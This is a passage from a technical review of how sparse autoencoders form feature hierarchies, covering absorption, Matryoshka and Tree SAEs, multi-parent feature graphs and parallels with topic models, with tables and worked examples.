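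Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with an SAE half the size, and adding them all to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work for a novel share of only a third when the dictionary doubles, so the share may depend on which sizes are compared. Random initialization probably explains little of the novelty, because 94% of features had a match when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size by the same rule.

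One novel feature fired on the phrase "make sure". The closest features in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of around 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where the feature fired than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. If every new feature had to have a parent, "make sure" would be placed under the nearest old feature. HSAE avoids some of these forced assignments by leaving a fifth of its features without a parent, but Luo and colleagues fixed that share in advance.

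A feature can be novel by this test and still have a clear parent. Suppose the football-specific part of a token's vector is twice as long as the sport part, so the vector is s + 2f. An SAE with only a sport feature leaves a squared error of 4. Adding a football feature with the direction s + 2f counts the sport part twice but reduces the error to 1. Because the error falls and the cosine between football and sport is only 0.45, football counts as novel even though it is a sport. In this simple setting, the error falls whenever the cosine is below 0.71, which is very close to the threshold for GPT-2. The share of features without any parent is therefore probably well below 43%.

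### Taking features apart

Leask and colleagues also asked whether the features of a large SAE are basic units or combinations. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first instead of on a network's activations. The meta-SAE rewrites each feature's direction as a sum of a few meta-features.

A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-features, applied to a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features, used about four meta-features for each feature. The Albert Einstein feature broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The rugby feature's parts included sport, references to Ireland and words starting with R. Absorption would produce these first-letter parts, because a narrow feature that absorbs "starts with R" has to include that direction itself.

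The meta-features resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of similar size, which supports the view that large SAEs partly recombine features that small ones already had. To test whether the parts made sense, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

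But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the rest may be noise or a poor fit, and some may be specific to rugby rather than to sport, Ireland or the letter R. A finer feature can therefore take over parts of broader ones and add something of its own.

### Training small and large dictionaries as one

Nabeshima and a team including Bussmann each proposed the same remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, the team's first post about it, describes the two projects as independent and parallel. Nabeshima and the team later published a joint paper.

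A Matryoshka SAE is a single SAE with its features in a fixed order. In the paper's main experiment, the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activations on their own, and so do the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536. Apart from a small term that keeps features in use, training minimises

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features and the sum runs over the five sizes. Suppose sport is in the first group and football in a later one. If sport stops firing on a football token, the first group reconstructs none of s + f, and its error is 2 instead of 1. Absorption still frees an active feature, but it now makes the small reconstruction worse.

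On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features, the results were:

| | Matryoshka SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train but were better at isolating single concepts. On almost all measures, they held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse. In a small network trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one that activated on female words, including the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on either name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had a broad feature that still covered both names, and separate features for Lily and Sue.

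These results are good evidence that much of the takeover comes from the training objective. The broad features came back even though the network's activations hadn't changed, and explained variance fell by two percentage points. The results are weaker evidence for a particular tree, because the training rewards a coarse-to-fine order, which doesn't by itself show which fine feature belongs to which coarse one.

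Chanin and colleagues point out that the remedy also makes hedging worse, because the first groups are in effect very small SAEs. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so they suggest giving the small groups less weight in the loss to make the two errors partly cancel out. In a simulation with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the small group gave almost perfect features. SAEs for Gemma that gave each group three quarters of the weight of the next larger one did better than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several measures. No single set of weights can correct every feature, since the right balance depends on how often each parent and child occur.

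### Hierarchies in image features

Most of this evidence comes from language, but Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six types of SAE on image encodings from three networks. For five of the types, they built the hierarchy afterwards, linking a parent to a child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity. The sixth, H-SAE, has a built-in hierarchy. It is the earlier design that pairs a small general SAE with specialised ones, not Luo and colleagues' HSAE.

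The table gives averages over three random seeds for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Every SAE had about 6,100 features, with 64 active per image in these tests.

| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Links | Features on the third level or deeper | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (TopK) | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 | 11.0% |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 | 10.7% |
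| Matryoshka, nested activity limits | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 | 11.2% |
| Groups with different sparsity penalties | 974 | 2,641 | 3 | 13.6% |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 | 11.5% |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.1% |

Only one type had a substantial third level, and that hierarchy may be less deep than it looks, because about 1,700 of its features overlapped so heavily with a sibling that they may be redundant. The matching pursuit SAE, which adds features one at a time to explain what the earlier features leave unexplained, had by far the lowest error and no hierarchy. All six types described the same encodings, so whether a hierarchy appeared depended heavily on how the researchers trained the SAE.

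Some branches made sense. One had birds at the top, with chickens below them and roosters, hens and eggs below those. Another put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". That grouping presumably comes from the captions CLIP was trained on, so it may describe the network accurately even though it would be a poor way to sort photographs.

The 90% rule excludes most cases where the parent stops firing. Grandien and colleagues still found what they call soft absorption, in which parent and child are both active but the parent weakens as the child gets stronger. Every type with a hierarchy had many families in which the two strengths were negatively correlated, although the average correlation was positive. They present this as a new finding, but *A is for Absorption* had already described something very similar in simulations. In one simulation where the parent's strength varied,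 the parent fired at 1 alone and at 0.22 alongside its child. A weaker parent isn't always a fault, since a picture of an egg can be clear evidence of an egg but only modest evidence of a chicken.

The graph statistics varied little between seeds, but that isn't enough to support Grandien and colleagues' conclusion that the learned structures are not sensitive to the training process. The ordinary SAE averaged 3,011 links, give or take 77, but two runs could have the same number of links and share none of them. H-SAE had exactly 5,776 links every time because its design fixes 361 parents with 16 children each, and its children were typically less specific than their parents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that nested training doesn't guarantee that Matryoshka SAEs learn the same features across runs or sparsity levels. A proper test would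 match the features between seeds and count how many links recur.

### The same failures in topic models

Topic models can go wrong in both ways too. As a counterpart to hedging, suppose a collection has six documents about sport, six about politics and four advertisements. With K = 2, the advertisements have to go somewhere, and two of them join each topic. With K = 3, they get a topic of their own. The sport topic at K = 2 then sends three quarters of its mass to sport and one quarter to advertising, but advertising gets only half its mass from sport. By the formula that Fukuyama and colleagues give, the sport topic's refinement score is

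2 × (3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2) = 1.75,

slightly below the maximum of 2. If all four advertisements had joined sport, the score would be a perfect 2, and advertising would look like a kind of sport. The score therefore detects a merger only when the merged material came from more than one topic.

The counterpart to absorption is harder to see. Suppose 30 reports on various sports contain only the word "team", ten football reports contain "team" and "goal" equally often, and reports on politics contain only "vote". With K = 2, LDA finds a sport topic and a politics topic. With K = 3, it can describe the football reports in two ways. In the first, a general sport topic contains "team", a football topic contains "goal", and every football report is half of each. In the second, the football topic contains both words, and the football reports include none of the general sport topic.

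Both solutions give every report exactly the right word probabilities. Dirichlet settings that favour few topics per document make the second more probable, much as a sparsity penalty favours absorption. Under NMF without such a penalty, both solutions fit the data perfectly, so which one it finds may depend on the random start.

The refinement score is 2 in both cases, because both finer topics come entirely from sport. Alignment coherence differs only slightly. The general topic keeps 35 of the sport topic's 40 units of mass in the first case and 30 in the second, for scores of 0.875 and 0.75, and an analyst could accept either as a stable topic. The analyst can tell the cases apart only by checking within the larger model whether football reports still have any membership in the general sport topic.

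## Does each topic or feature have only one parent?

A topic about taxes for new stadiums belongs under politics as much as under sport. Rank-two splitting can't put it under both, and HSAE also allows a feature at most one parent. Topic alignment allows any number of parents, and some researchers now build graphs of SAE features in which a child can have several. They disagree about whether the extra links describe the concepts better or only show which features tend to occur together.

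### Topic alignment and hierarchical LDA

Fukuyama and colleagues write that "topic alignment is not a hierarchical method", even though its diagrams can look like trees. They contrast it with hierarchical LDA, which limits each document to the topics on one path from the root of its tree to a leaf. In hierarchical LDA, a tennis report might combine a sport topic, with words such as "competition" and "training", and a tennis topic, with words such as "racket". The sport topic holds the vocabulary its subtopics share, so a document can use it together with a subtopic. In topic alignment, the sport topic belongs to a smaller model, and the tennis topic in a larger one usually has to include "competition" as well.

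| | Hierarchical LDA | Topic alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Parents of a topic | One | Any number, with weights |
| Topics a document can mix | Those on one path | Any in the same model |
| Additional choices | Depth, and how readily new topics form | Which sizes to fit, and the kind of weight |

On the vaginal bacteria data, one hierarchical LDA model took longer to fit than 15 ordinary models took to fit and align. The gap is probably larger in practice, since an analyst would need to fit hierarchical LDA several times to choose its two extra settings. But the times depend on the programs used, and they don't show which method describes the bacteria better.

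The redundancy that Fukuyama and colleagues found in hierarchical LDA comes from the rule that a document follows one path. A report on taxes for a stadium can go through sport or politics but not both, so the model may need a second tax topic in the sport branch. This is an argument against the one-path rule, which is separate from the rule that each topic has one parent. STROD, for example, gives every topic one parent but lets a document draw on any branch, so it wouldn't need the duplicate.

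Topic alignment can record two parents for a topic, but it doesn't show why the topic has two. Suppose a larger model has a topic for ten reports on stadium taxes. If the smaller model described each report as half sport and half politics, the product weights give the new topic an inflow of 1/2 from each. The inflows are the same if the smaller model put five reports entirely in sport and five entirely in politics. The topic combines two subjects in the first case, but in the second a boundary may just have moved, as it did for the six documents on a line. The analyst has to check individual reports' memberships to distinguish the two cases.

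### How activation coverage goes wrong

SAE features don't divide a fixed total, so a child can have two complete parents. If "blue" and "square" both fire whenever "blue square" does, each has an activation coverage of 1. But features with unrelated meanings can also have high coverage, and Cao and Thai describe two ways this happens.

One involves features that fire very often. They studied a feature that was active on 20% of tokens and had no meaning they could identify. Its direction was close to the one along which the network's activations vary most. Most of the rarer, interpretable features had perfect coverage with it. Frequency alone can't explain this, because a feature that fired on a random 20% of tokens would have a coverage of about 0.2 with any child. The frequent feature must be more likely to fire in the contexts where the others do, but that doesn't make it a broader version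 of them.

The other involves weak activations. A feature for time fired on weekdays, "today" and "morning". Two of its supposed children were narrower time features, but a third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was also weakly active on those words, and coverage counts any activation above zero. Raising the threshold would remove some of these links, but it would also remove links to genuine parents whose activations weaken when their children fire, as in soft absorption.

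Both examples come from Cao and Thai's Tree SAEs, in which a child can fire only when its assigned parent does. This rule may therefore explain the perfect coverage. However, Cao and Thai also found a similar false child, with a coverage of 0.98, in a Matryoshka SAE, which has no such rule.

### The reconstruction condition

Cao and Thai add a condition on directions. Let d* be the direction of the child's concept in the activation space, and let d_c and d_p be the decoder directions of the child and parent, all with length one. The reconstruction score is

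S = min(d*·d_c, d*·d_p),

which is high only if both features point partly towards the concept. To estimate d*, they train a linear probe to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens. The two narrower time features had high scores with the time feature, and the political one had a low score.

Coverage is still necessary. Using direction alone would place "Monday" under a feature that fired on prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly", because that feature's direction correlated better with the probe for "Monday" than the time feature's did.

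A real parent can also get a low reconstruction score, depending on how the probe works. In the earlier example of 100 tokens, football tokens had the vector s + f, other sports had s, and unrelated tokens had zero. The probe that separates football from everything else by the widest margin has the direction f, because s doesn't help to tell football from other sports, so sport scores zero as football's parent. A probe based on the difference between the two average vectors would have the direction (2/3)s + f, and sport's correlation with it would be 0.55.

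### Tree SAE

Tree SAE builds both conditions into its training. Its features are arranged in two or four layers, and each feature has one parent in a coarser layer or hangs directly from the root. The program sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent is active, which guarantees coverage. For the directions, it relies on a loss much like that of a Matryoshka SAE:

Σₗ ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂ₗ)‖²,

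where x̂ₗ is the contribution of layer l. The coarser layers have to reconstruct x without the child, so the parent's direction should come to include part of the child's concept.

During training, the program also moves inactive children to parents that have accumulated more training error while active. Suppose two parents have errors of 60 and 20 and there are four children to distribute. If the first parent gets three children and the second gets one, each child has an error of 20 to correct. If each parent gets two, the second parent's children have only 10 each. The program uses the first arrangement because a child with little error to correct may never learn anything. A child's new parent therefore depends on where reconstruction is poor, and any shared meaning has to develop afterwards.

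Cao and Thai tested the links on GPT-2 small, using SAEs with about 24,000 features. They sampled 100 parents from each SAE and counted a link as correct if parent and child were both among the five features most correlated with the child's probe. Tree SAEs had a much lower error rate than ordinary TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs. Within Tree SAEs, the built-in links were only slightly more accurate than links inferred from co-activation, so most of the advantage seems to come from the features rather than the built-in links.

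The comparison favours Tree SAE because its loss is designed to satisfy the condition being tested. More independent support is that siblings fired together less than 3% of the time, as expected if they divide up their parent's cases. Cao and Thai acknowledge that some links still violate the reconstruction condition and that the rigid structure leaves many features inactive. We can't tell from these results whether one parent is enough, because the design doesn't allow a feature to have two.

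### Letting whole sets of parents compete

When researchers don't limit the number of parents, many features have more than one. Grandien and colleagues allow this in their graphs of image features, but remove any direct link that repeats a longer route, so that a grandparent doesn't count as a second parent. Their ordinary SAE still averaged 3,011 links among 2,120 features. If each feature had only one parent, there could be at most 2,119 links, so nearly 900 of the 3,011 lead to additional parents. Some of these links are probably false, since Grandien and colleagues say a typical failure of these graphs is to group features that co-activate only spuriously.

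Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, try to separate the real additional parents from the false ones. Their adaptive graph SAE (AG-SAE) allows up to three parents per feature and judges each set of parents as a whole. For a child with activation z_c and direction d_c, the support for a set P is

support(P) = 1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σ z_p d_p‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖²,

where the sum runs over the parents in P and E is the average over tokens on which the child fires. Support is 1 if the parents' combined contribution equals the child's, and 0 if there are no parents.

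Suppose a feature for stadium taxes contributes s + p + r, where s is the sport direction, p is the politics direction and r is specific to stadium taxes. All three have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The sport and politics features fire with strength 1 on the same tokens, and so does an unrelated weather feature whose direction is perpendicular to all three.

| Candidate parents | Squared error | Support |
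|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| Sport | 2 | 1/3 |
| Politics | 2 | 1/3 |
| Sport and politics | 1 | 2/3 |
| Sport, politics and weather | 2 | 1/3 |

A set of parents must beat every smaller set within it, including the empty set, and every alternative of the same size. Sport and politics together pass this test here, while weather does not, despite its perfect coverage. AG-SAE also requires all the parents to be active together on at least 40% of the child's activations. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, which excludes features that only copy their parents. The program then uses the graph to retrain the features, partly by moving absorbed content from children back to parents, and recomputes every set of parents.

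This score misses parents whose directions the child doesn't share. In a hierarchy without absorption, the stadium feature should contribute only r, and its parents should supply the sport and politics parts. The parents' support would then be −2, and the empty set would score highest. Cao and Thai found that parents and children with perfect coverage were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.04 in a Tree SAE and 0.06 in an ordinary one. They compare a parent with the child's concept, while Shen and colleagues compare it with the child feature's own direction, so the two teams can disagree about the same link.

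### Results in a toy model and a language model

Shen and colleagues first used artificial data with 24 features. Eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A child could fire only when all its parents did. They also prepared 32 false answers: 4 correlated but unrelated features, 12 ancestors more distant than a parent, and 16 single parents taken from the true pairs.

| | Features recovered (of 24) | One-parent sets (of 8) | Two-parent sets (of 8) | False answers avoided (of 32) |
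|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree SAE | 10 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| HSAE | 23 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| AG-SAE | 24 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

Tree SAE and HSAE couldn't have found the pairs of parents, because they allow each feature only one parent. Their failure on six of the eight single parents is more informative, especially for HSAE. It recovered nearly all the features, so recovering features evidently doesn't guarantee finding the right links between them. However, the artificial data gave related features correlated directions, which suits AG-SAE's score. The test also included only four cases where features were merely correlated.

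Shen and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B using the same layer and dictionary sizes as one of Luo and colleagues' HSAE experiments. Of the 30,718 active features, 65% had neither parents nor children, and 12% had children but no parents. Among the 7,091 features with parents, 24% had two or three. That share was 25% with biomedical text and 33% in a different network, Qwen3.5 2B. In the Gemma graph, 28% of links ran from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, so a method that looks for parents only in smaller dictionaries would miss them.

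They then checked samples of links on new text in three ways. The parents had to predict the child's contribution better than smaller or alternative sets, the child had to add something to the reconstruction, and a language model given descriptions of the features had to rate the relation as sensible.

| Method | Sensible, one-parent links | Passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 76.9% | 69.6% |
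| Independent SAEs, linked afterwards | 69.1% | 40.6% |
| HSAE | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| Matryoshka SAE, several parents allowed | 30.4% | 25.4% |
| Tree SAE | 23.3% | 18.8% |

The first two checks resemble the rules AG-SAE uses to choose its links, so the language model's judgments are better evidence. AG-SAE's lead over independent SAEs is much smaller by those judgments. Tree SAE did poorly, unlike in Cao and Thai's own tests. Nearly perpendicular directions would make Tree SAE's links fail the prediction check, but they can't explain why the language model rejected so many. Shen and colleagues also trained their own version of Tree SAE on a different network, which may account for part of the difference.

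### Reasons to keep a single parent

The percentages understate how useful HSAE is for navigating a whole dictionary. HSAE gives a parent to about 22,900 features, four fifths of those below its top level, while AG-SAE gives one to 7,091. If the rates in the samples hold for all the links, nearly 12,000 HSAE features have a parent that passes all three checks, compared with roughly 5,000 in AG-SAE. HSAE would also have about 11,000 links that fail at least one check, compared with about 2,000 in AG-SAE. The better choice depends on whether missing links or wrong ones do more harm.

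A tree is also easier to read because there is only one route from the top to each feature. With two parents at each of three levels, there can be eight routes to a single feature. Grandien and colleagues point out that a hierarchy lets users adjust a concept and all its refinements together when they steer a network. If sport is only one of two parents of stadium taxes, it is unclear whether suppressing sport should suppress stadium taxes too.

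Searching for a single parent is also simpler. Twelve candidates give twelve possible single parents but 298 possible sets of one, two or three, and a larger search is more likely to find a good fit by chance. When Shen and colleagues built sets of parents one link at a time, only 35% of the sets with several parents passed the prediction check on new text, compared with 66% when they judged whole sets using the same features. Allowing more parents can make a graph worse unless the method has a good way to reject spurious ones.

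### Telling a second parent from a correlation

Some false parents disappear when researchers count co-occurrences within smaller pieces of data. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build a graph of image features in which a child can have several parents. They warn that counting co-occurrences across whole images may make "field" look like a parent of "cow", since cows often stand in fields. They therefore count how often both features fire on the same small patch, since a cow and the field around it usually fall in different patches. Dividing documents into paragraphs could help topic models in the same way, since recipes and advertising seldom appear in the same paragraph.

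Smaller pieces don't fully solve the problem, because the time and politics features fired on the same tokens. A stricter test is to choose the parents using one part of the data, then measure how much worse they predict the child on another part when one parent is removed. Shen and colleagues did this for a feature that fired on references to appellants in court cases. AG-SAE had given it three parents: one for appellate language, one for the words "appeal" and "appellant", including non-legal uses, and one for the parties to a lawsuit.

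| Parents used | Fit on new text |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.550 |
| Without appellate language | 0.454 |
| Without "appeal" and "appellant" | 0.441 |
| Without parties to a lawsuit | 0.346 |
| Best single parent | 0.245 |
| Best alternative set of three | 0.463 |

The child fired on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents were active, but on at most 38% of any one parent's tokens. So it behaves almost like the overlap of the three, as "blue square" is the overlap of "blue" and "square". A merely correlated feature should add little once the true parents are present. Shen and colleagues picked this case because it was easy to interpret, so it is a good illustration of the test but weaker evidence of how often features pass it.

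Testing predictions on new text from the same source can't expose a correlation that holds throughout that source. If nearly every cow in a collection of photographs stands in a field, "field" may still help predict "cow" in held-out photographs. Researchers would need to keep the features and links fixed and test them on photographs of cows on beaches and in barns. A real parent should still fire whenever the child does, whereas "field" should not. Shen and colleagues' experiment with biomedical text doesn't test this, because they trained new features and built a new graph instead of checking the old links.
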